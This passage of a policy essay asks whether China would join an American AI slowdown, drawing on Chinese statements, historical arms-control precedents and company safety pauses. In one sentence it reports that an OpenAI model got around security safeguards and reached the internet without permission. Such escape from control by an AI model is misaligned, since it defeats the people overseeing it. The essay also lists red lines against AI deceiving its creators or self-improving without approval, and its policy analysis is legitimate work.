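| Statements by scientists | Little, since they don't bind the state | Calls for red lines, including one on AI that improves itself |
| Company commitments | Some staff and testing | Promises to test models, without penalties |
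| Technical guidance | Some compliance work | A national framework that covers loss of control |
| Binding rules on catastrophic risk | Delays, and perhaps cancelled models | A general clause on monitoring risk, with no known limit on dangerous models |
| Slowing in fact | Months of progress | No known case for the sake of catastrophic risk |

### Speeches and plans

On April 25, 2025, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the official summary, he told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted laws, ethical rules and systems for early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. But he spent more of the session on how to build AI, telling the officials to acknowledge the gaps, become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, and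 concentrate on putting AI to use.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan has a similar balance. China published it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan came out. Most of its 13 points concern spreading AI through data centres, shared data, open-source models and help for developing countries. On safety, China asked governments to assess risks promptly, test systems, grade them by risk and share information about threats. It did not propose a level of capability at which developers should stop. Publishing the plan also required little sacrifice from China, which would gain influence if other countries adopted it.

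The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). It is hard to know which risks he meant, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. An official who uses it may be worried about a model that escapes control, foreign spies, or political content that the party wants to suppress.

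### Scientists and companies

Chinese scientists have been more specific. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western researchers have written joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, who put the American lead at two to three months. At the first meeting, in England, they asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

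In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. AI systems should not seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, deceive their creators, or copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify.

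Amodei's waiting period, which is part of the current American debate, would delay the use of a new model in building its successor. The Beijing red line on self-improvement would forbid a model from doing that work without people's approval and help. Some influential people in China, including some who advise the government, therefore support limits at least as strict as Amodei's. But the government did not sign any of these statements and has not adopted the red lines as rules.

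In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments include no penalties and no minimum standard. Nine months after DeepSeek signed, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards. Moonshot published no results on cyber, biology or chemistry when it announced Kimi K3 in 2026.

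Zhipu, a Chinese frontier developer now called Z.ai, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it signed the same commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories agreed to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were supposed to publish their policies by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

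The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more detailed work. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. This work shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests, but not what Beijing would do if a leading Chinese model failed one.

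Voluntary promises are no more enforceable in the United States than in China, so an American who dismisses the Chinese commitments as unenforceable would also have to dismiss the September 2026 White House accord.

### Guidance, binding rules and actual delays

In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. The framework covers the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and one of its principles is that developers should prevent loss of control over AI. It isn't legally binding, but it matters more than a speech because Chinese regulators often turn guidance into technical standards, which they then use to enforce binding rules.

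China's binding AI rules mostly serve purposes such as censorship. Sheehan's June 2026 account of them mentions no requirement to test models for weapons knowledge or loss of control. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but its terms are general and set no threshold that developers must stay below.

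Beijing could probably add such a test quickly, because regulators already require other tests before public release. But those tests come just before release, and a joint slowdown would also have to cover training and the use of new models inside a company. Regulators would need different powers to do that.

No Chinese developer or regulator is known to have postponed or stopped a training run because of catastrophic risk. But Beijing has accepted slower progress for other reasons. Its content rules delayed some releases for months in 2023, and it has discouraged companies from buying American chips that would have helped them.

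In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" because the Chinese were building their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent had reason to present the trade as small, but his account fits earlier reports that Beijing was holding buyers back. A government that wanted the strongest possible model next year above all else would probably have let its companies buy the chips. So Beijing does give up speed for things it values more, which have been political control and independence from American suppliers. There is no sign yet that it values safety from catastrophe as highly.

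### Is China racing to superintelligence?

How much Beijing would lose from a joint slowdown depends on what it wants from AI. If it mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, it could accept a limit on frontier training and still get most of that. If it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States, accepting the limit would mean giving up that goal.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, or public signs that China is trying to get there first. In 2024, by contrast, an official American commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI.

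China's plans support their view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for its AI+ programme. It wants new AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of key sectors by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets without ever having the world's best model. Xi has also told the Politburo to concentrate on applications. And Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models. It would be odd for the government to allow this if it thought whoever has the best model will dominate everyone else.

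The best evidence on the other side is that DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are aiming for human-level AI or beyond, which they would have little reason to say if they cared only about making factories more efficient. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said for years that the company exists to build human-level AI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that human-level AI was only the beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add more. DeepSeek has since raised about $15 billion.

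The sums are large for China but small compared with American spending. Alibaba's original plan was about $18 billion a year for all its cloud and AI infrastructure, less than Alexander expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6 alone. Part of the gap exists because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending is weak evidence of low ambition.

There are also some signs of the controls that Rendall and colleagues could not find. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Chinese labs now seem to be keeping some of their best models private, according to Anthropic. Neither comes close to the secrecy of a nuclear programme, but a government starting to race might begin this way. A secret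 state project would also leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule one out.

Several Chinese labs are trying to build superintelligence, but the government's public targets and most of its rhetoric are about using AI. The government matters more to whether China would slow down. It has already told companies not to buy certain chips, and it could probably make Alibaba stop a training run.

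An interest in applications would not make agreement easy, however. If both countries stopped at the same time, China would have to accept the American lead for as long as the deal lasted, or ask for something in return, such as chips. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing, so its aims in 2026 are not a reliable guide to its aims in 2028.

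### Beijing's answer to the slowdown call

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei argued that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he asked the US government to maintain its chip controls.

The next day, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote in an editorial quoted by ABC News that the essay seemed to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On September 14, China's commerce ministry cited the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. The ministry was treating one executive's essay as American policy, although the American president had rejected the essay's main proposal that weekend.

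The foreign ministry was more careful. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and he asked all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo supported cooperation but did not respond to the idea of slowing down or say whether China thought AI was advancing too fast.

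Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, said Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiang added that Amodei openly sought to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. State media chose these critics, but Xiang described the plan accurately.

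Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, said Beijing would ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute. She told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a chokehold over its technology. Under Amodei's plan, China would slow down while the United States further restricted its access to compute.

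These replies rejected Amodei's plan. They came from ministries and the party's own press, so they deserve more weight than a stray comment by an academic. But the plan asked China to help preserve a lead that Amodei wants the United States to have, and almost any Chinese government would have refused, even one seriously worried about superintelligence. The plan also did not come from the American government. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments also said halting AI was not an option, so China was not alone in its reluctance.

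### The September and November summits

Less than two weeks later, Xi went to Washington for a state visit. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their talks on AI and work together to prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). The title phrase became China's standard wording.

During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's published text. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according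 to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese text didn't use it.

The wording is a minor point, but it shows that the two governments published parallel statements rather than one agreed text. The passages on AI don't define an incident, require either side to report one, or limit training, compute or release. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts told it the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. A channel like this could be valuable if a model escaped onto the internet or someone mistook an AI accident for an attack, but neither country has to slow down to use it.

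Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and took positions nearly opposite to what one would expect from the China argument. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to "minimum guardrails" but doesn't specify them.

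However, Xi knew that Trump opposed international limits, so he could ask for cooperation on safety with little risk that anyone would hold him to it. "Always under human control" is also too vague to restrict anything. A company could train models as fast as its chips allowed and still say that people were in control of them.

The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that competition would not affect this. But this account comes from Bessent's spoken remarks, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

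In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and their governments put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's description rather than a written statement. Even a signed version would limit only how armies use AI, not how fast the two countries develop it.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Beijing still held the meeting. Official Chinese coverage was warm, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". This supports Bessent's view that China will talk about AI despite the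 controls, but it doesn't show whether China would accept a burdensome limit under the same conditions.

### Refusing one plan and refusing any deal

Chinese leaders and scientists have expressed concern about AI risk often and in some detail, but there is no comparable evidence that Beijing is willing to slow down. People who want the United States to adopt a measure alone should therefore assume that China will not choose to slow down in response, and set r in the formula to zero, or below zero if they expect China to speed up.

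That does favour the China argument, but its supporters often go further and say that China would never agree to slow down. That prediction is untested, because the American government has not proposed a joint slowdown. The clearest refusals by a head of government have come from Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September and opposed global regulation in November, although he agreed to talks on AI risks.

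China's present behaviour doesn't show whether it would slow down if the United States did. While the American president promises to stay ahead, a Chinese government that wanted to race regardless would do so, but so would one that preferred for both countries to slow down and expected the Americans to keep going. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only when each side believes the other will do it too.

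If Beijing would always rather race, a deal could work only with strict inspections and penalties heavy enough to change its mind. If it would prefer a mutual slowdown, inspections would mainly have to reassure both sides. Strand is pessimistic because he thinks both countries have enormous incentives to keep developing AI, but he points out that nuclear rivals eventually began to discuss limits.

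The argument also applies differently to measures that depend on China doing the same. Congress could, for example, pass a waiting period that took effect only when China adopted one that inspectors could check. If China refused, American companies would not be delayed. An opponent could still object that China might cheat, or that negotiating would distract from the race, but not that China would gain from refusing.

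### What would be stronger evidence

Several things would show more than another speech. In rough order of how much they would cost China, they are:

1. A shared definition of an AI incident, and a case in which China used the new channel to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies.
2. Safety policies from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot that name the results at which they would stop, followed by a release that one of them delayed for that reason.
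3. A binding rule that requires tests for cyberattack, weapons knowledge and loss of control, and forbids the release or internal use of a model that fails.
4. A formal Chinese proposal with numbers in it, such as a cap on training compute or a minimum wait between models, and an offer to let foreigners verify it.
5. A measurable slowdown at Chinese labs during a period of American restraint, beyond what pass-through would explain.

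The last of these, a delay by a Chinese lab, would be the hardest to interpret. The lab might have fallen behind because it was short of chips or of American models to copy, and Beijing could still describe the delay as restraint. Analysts would need to see chips sitting idle, or reassigned from training models to serving customers, before they counted the delay as a choice.

The pessimists' case would also be stronger if China rejected a specific and balanced offer that didn't ask it to accept tighter chip controls, or if it responded to an American delay by buying more chips and starting larger training runs. A large, secret state programme to build superintelligence would also be strong evidence for their case, especially if it began before the United States had one.

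The easiest way to learn more would be for the United States to make an offer and see how China responds. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

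## What restraint can achieve without an agreement

The United States could also slow down first and then invite China to follow. People who make the China argument count this as a pure loss, but one country's restraint could pay off in four ways even if nobody has signed anything:

- Its own systems become less dangerous, whatever other countries do.
- The rival takes it as a sign of good faith and responds with a matching step.
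- Other companies and governments copy the practice.
- Rivals that depend on its advances slow down too, which is the pass-through in the formula for the lead.

A country can reduce the total risk of catastrophe by making only its own systems safer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that American and Chinese systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent. If restraint halves the American risk and nothing changes in China, the total falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 14.5 percent. The benefit would shrink if American restraint made Chinese systems more dangerous, perhaps because Chinese developers rushed to overtake, but the Chinese risk would have to rise from 10 percent to almost 15 percent to cancel it out.

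### Osgood's theory of small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the best-known theory of how one side's restraint could lead the other to respond. In 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, that the arms race itself gave some reason for hope (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). He reasoned that each great power was already set up to respond to the other's moves, so it might respond to a reduction too.

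Osgood called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains how it works. A country takes a conciliatory step that is small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince its adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the country takes a bigger one. Otherwise, the country can reverse its first step without much harm.

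The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules. A country should announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite a response. It should also vary the steps, using science, trade and culture as well as weapons, and keep going for a considerable time even if the adversary doesn't respond. Continuing that long without a response is difficult for a country with a lead of only a few months.

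A signal is convincing only if a government with bad intentions would be unlikely to send it. Suppose an American pause would shorten the US lead by one month but persuade China to slow down by three. A US government that secretly planned to race would also pause, because it would end up two months better off. Chinese officials who worked this out would learn nothing about US intentions from the pause. To be believed, a government has to give up more than a deceiver could expect to gain before the other side found out. Osgood's method partly addresses this problem through repetition, because a government that was only pretending would have to keep making sacrifices.

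Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, recommends GRIT for American and Russian arms control, but cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states. Wheeler argues that GRIT does not ensure that a rival who cooperated on small matters will do so on larger ones, and that the temptation to cheat increases with each round.

### Kennedy and nuclear tests, 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech adds that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech in translation, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

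According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. The two governments agreed on a hotline within another week. On July 25 they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* says that treaty helped lead to the 1968 Non-proliferation Treaty.

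This is the best precedent for acting first, but Khrushchev needed little persuading. According to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013), he had written to Kennedy in December 1962 that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to two unusual circumstances, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy also gave up little at first, because the United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests in November 1962.

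The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which meant neither country needed inspectors on the other's territory. Both countries then carried out hundreds more tests underground, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed weapons development.

Historians can't be sure that Kennedy was using Osgood's method. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found a record in Kennedy's papers of a copy sent from Ann Arbor. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from West Germany and other allies, the coming election, and Soviet proposals that Washington would have had to match. Bunn replies that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson.

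The Soviet Union had also tried acting first, announcing a unilateral halt to nuclear tests in March 1958. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. The United States kept testing that year while experts from both sides studied how to detect violations. Late in the year, both countries began an informal halt, which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

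### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and limited its research to defensive work such as vaccines. American officials thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones and would be worse off if poorer countries learned to make them.

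The Soviet Union publicly responded as Nixon would have wanted, joining the United States and Britain in 1972 in signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. But Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

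The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so cheating was easy. Nixon's signal also seems to have failed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed the Americans were giving up their programme.

People who make the China argument can fairly cite this case, because the rival signed a ban and then used it as cover. Yet the United States lost little. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and closing its own programme removed the danger of an American accident or theft. A country that gave up frontier AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

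### Bush, Gorbachev and short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty.

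Bidgood counts Bush, like Kennedy, among the presidents who used Osgood's approach. But Bush and Gorbachev both wanted this result. A coup against Gorbachev had failed the month before, and Bush worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. The American weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved that summer. Gorbachev also worried about control of the warheads, and he was short of money.

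Moving quickly meant that neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals. American officials later accused Russia of not completing its withdrawals, and in recent years they have estimated that it keeps between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, far more than the United States does.

### The anti-satellite pledge, 2022

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct tests in which a missile launched from the ground or a ship destroys a satellite. Russia had conducted such a test five months earlier and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. More than 30 other countries, mostly American allies, made the same pledge. In December, 155 countries voted for it at the United Nations.

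Many other countries followed the American example, but Russia and China, the two rivals that mattered most, voted against the resolution and did not make the pledge. They preferred their own proposed treaty, and objected that the American proposal banned only certain tests and let countries keep the missiles. Their objection had merit, since the United States had already destroyed a satellite with a ship-launched missile in 2008.

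### When rivals matched the step

| Case | Did the rival already want this limit? | Could outsiders detect a violation? | Did the rival match the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes, mostly | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Apparently not | Only with difficulty | On paper, but it cheated |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Yes | Only in part | Yes, though probably not in full |
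| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No | Yes, from the debris | No |

The rival's own wishes seem to have mattered most, though four famous cases can't establish a rule. Khrushchev and Gorbachev both had reasons to want a limit even before the American president acted. Being able to detect violations helped the test ban last, but Russia and China did not join the anti-satellite pledge even though violations of it could be detected.

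The size of a sacrifice explains less about how rivals respond than the theory of costly signals would suggest. Kennedy and Bush gave up things that the United States hardly needed at the time, and their rivals responded within days. Nixon destroyed the US stocks of biological weapons, and Soviet officials still didn't believe him. Kennedy and Bush both took a specific public step that the rival could also take without accepting a permanent disadvantage.

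AI fits these conditions poorly. Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to slow frontier development, and satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. China would also have to stop while it was behind. Governments could, like the 1963 negotiators, begin with something outsiders can see, such as the release of new models. But developers might then carry on out of sight, as the weapons laboratories did.

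### The dispute over pausing first

Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China" and open talks. A full pause would be convincing, since a government determined to race would be unlikely to stop all its companies' research. But it would be a very large first step, and Osgood wanted first steps small enough to be safe.

A time limit would reduce the risk. If a two-month pause delayed American developers by two months and Chinese developers by one, the US lead would shrink by one month. The United States could then resume development if Beijing didn't respond. Starting with a four-month lead, it could try this three times and still be a month ahead. But Chinese officials would probably find a two-month pause less convincing than an open-ended one.

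Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On December 6 he wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should try". He also doubted that such a pause would last, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

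Amodei's company had already set this condition in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), it said that a real pause would require companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable rules.

Amodei considers a different kind of slowdown more realistic than a joint pause. Democracies would hold China back with better security and export controls, while China would limit its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party. This plan needs less trust, but it assumes Chinese leaders will come to fear AI enough to slow down while the United States is still ahead. When a reporter asked about Amodei's comments on December 8, the Chinese foreign ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" without accepting or rejecting a pause.

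It can also be hard to tell whether a rival is responding at all. On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). This was probably a scheduled update rather than a response to the essay, since China had published the first two versions in September 2024 and 2025.

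As a compromise between Lifland's and Amodei's positions, the United States could make a conditional promise like Kennedy's, to hold back for as long as China does. Copying his wording would be risky, though. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could both already test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so either could resume if the other did. If American companies promised not to train anything better than today's best model until someone else did, Chinese developers could catch up completely before the promise lapsed. A safer promise would end earlier, for example when the best Chinese model came within two months of the best American one. Officials would need a reliable estimate of the gap to apply it.

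### How good practices might spread

Amodei does think that a company should act alone in some ways, and he calls his theory of how this works the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The theory works best for a leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

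His evidence comes mostly from his own experience, but public records offer some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. More companies, including China's Zhipu, then promised such policies at the Seoul summit, and SB 53 eventually made them compulsory for large developers in California. However, OpenAI and Google might have written their policies without Anthropic's example, and publishing a policy demands much less of a company than slowing down.

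Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Amodei says the White House accord encouraged steps like Anthropic's across the industry, but the accord's outside auditors could have much less access than Anthropic promised its evaluators.

### Whether companies copied Anthropic's slowdown

Anthropic announced its training delay and its 14-day wait on November 30. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment work, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei argued that even a 14-day wait would stop a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one (quoted in *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece, 2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).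 These steps probably delay American AI progress by weeks at most, and the pause in releases also gives companies that distill Anthropic's models less to copy.

OpenAI responded within hours but did not adopt the same wait. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They wanted companies to have safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that their plan was less specific than Amodei's and did not mention a role for government.

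OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't fully reflect the gains from reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI had already slowed down on its own, though. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September it delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause came two months before Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI can't have been copying it. OpenAI may also have been ahead on at least one other practice. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points to a footnote in Amodei's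 essay, where he notes that OpenAI began assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment in the summer. However, OpenAI paused because of an accident, whereas Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

Google seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported on November 29 that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly credited the faster pace of Gemini releases to recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow that process.

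By December 8 no other leading company was known to have followed Anthropic with a waiting period or a training delay. Eight days is too short to judge whether the practice will spread, which might take months. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic's.

Still, AI companies have found it much easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to do it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, White House support for the race and plans for enormous stock market listings push them not to. Companies don't always give in to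 these pressures. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after it began trading on the stock market, and OpenAI put off its own listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Customers may not reward such choices. InfoQ found little support among the people who replied to the two companies' posts, and one of them hoped that Google would crush both companies. Online comments are a poor guide to what customers will buy, but there is no sign in them yet of the pressure on competitors that Amodei expects.

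No Chinese developer is known to have copied Anthropic's wait either, and outsiders would have trouble telling if one had. They can't easily confirm that Anthropic itself is keeping to it. An auditor could confirm this with the model-weight fingerprints that annawang proposed, and a step that rivals could check would be more convincing than a company's word.

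## What a Chinese lead would cost

Losing a month or two of the American lead matters only if falling behind is dangerous. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks fear even a small Chinese lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*).

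In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could put 10 million of them on military strategy and as many again on drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He thinks a war between a country with such a data centre and one without powerful AI, or one three years behind, could be like Marines from the Second World War fighting medieval swordsmen. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent.

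Three years is far longer than any gap now expected, though. Starting from an eight-month lead, the United States would have to lose 44 months to China to end up three years behind. Amodei's comparison is a good reason to avoid falling that far behind, but we can't infer from it how much harm a two-month Chinese lead would do.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. China can't match the American breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing puts them to work faster than America does, its hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap,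 second-tier AI to much of the developing world.

Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", but in the detailed version of the second scenario China never does. Chinese models trail American ones by about as much as they do now, and most of the harm comes from how widely China uses them. Anthropic blames this outcome on chip sales, smuggling and copying, not safety rules. The scenarios are a better argument for export controls than against restraint, although a rule that shortened the American lead would move the United States closer to the second scenario.

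Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the step from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination an "incomplete link chain", a debater's term for an argument with missing steps. He asks what the lead is in, how large it is, how long it will last and whether it can defeat the other side's defences. The answers depend a good deal on how AI might be turned into power.

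### Cyber operations

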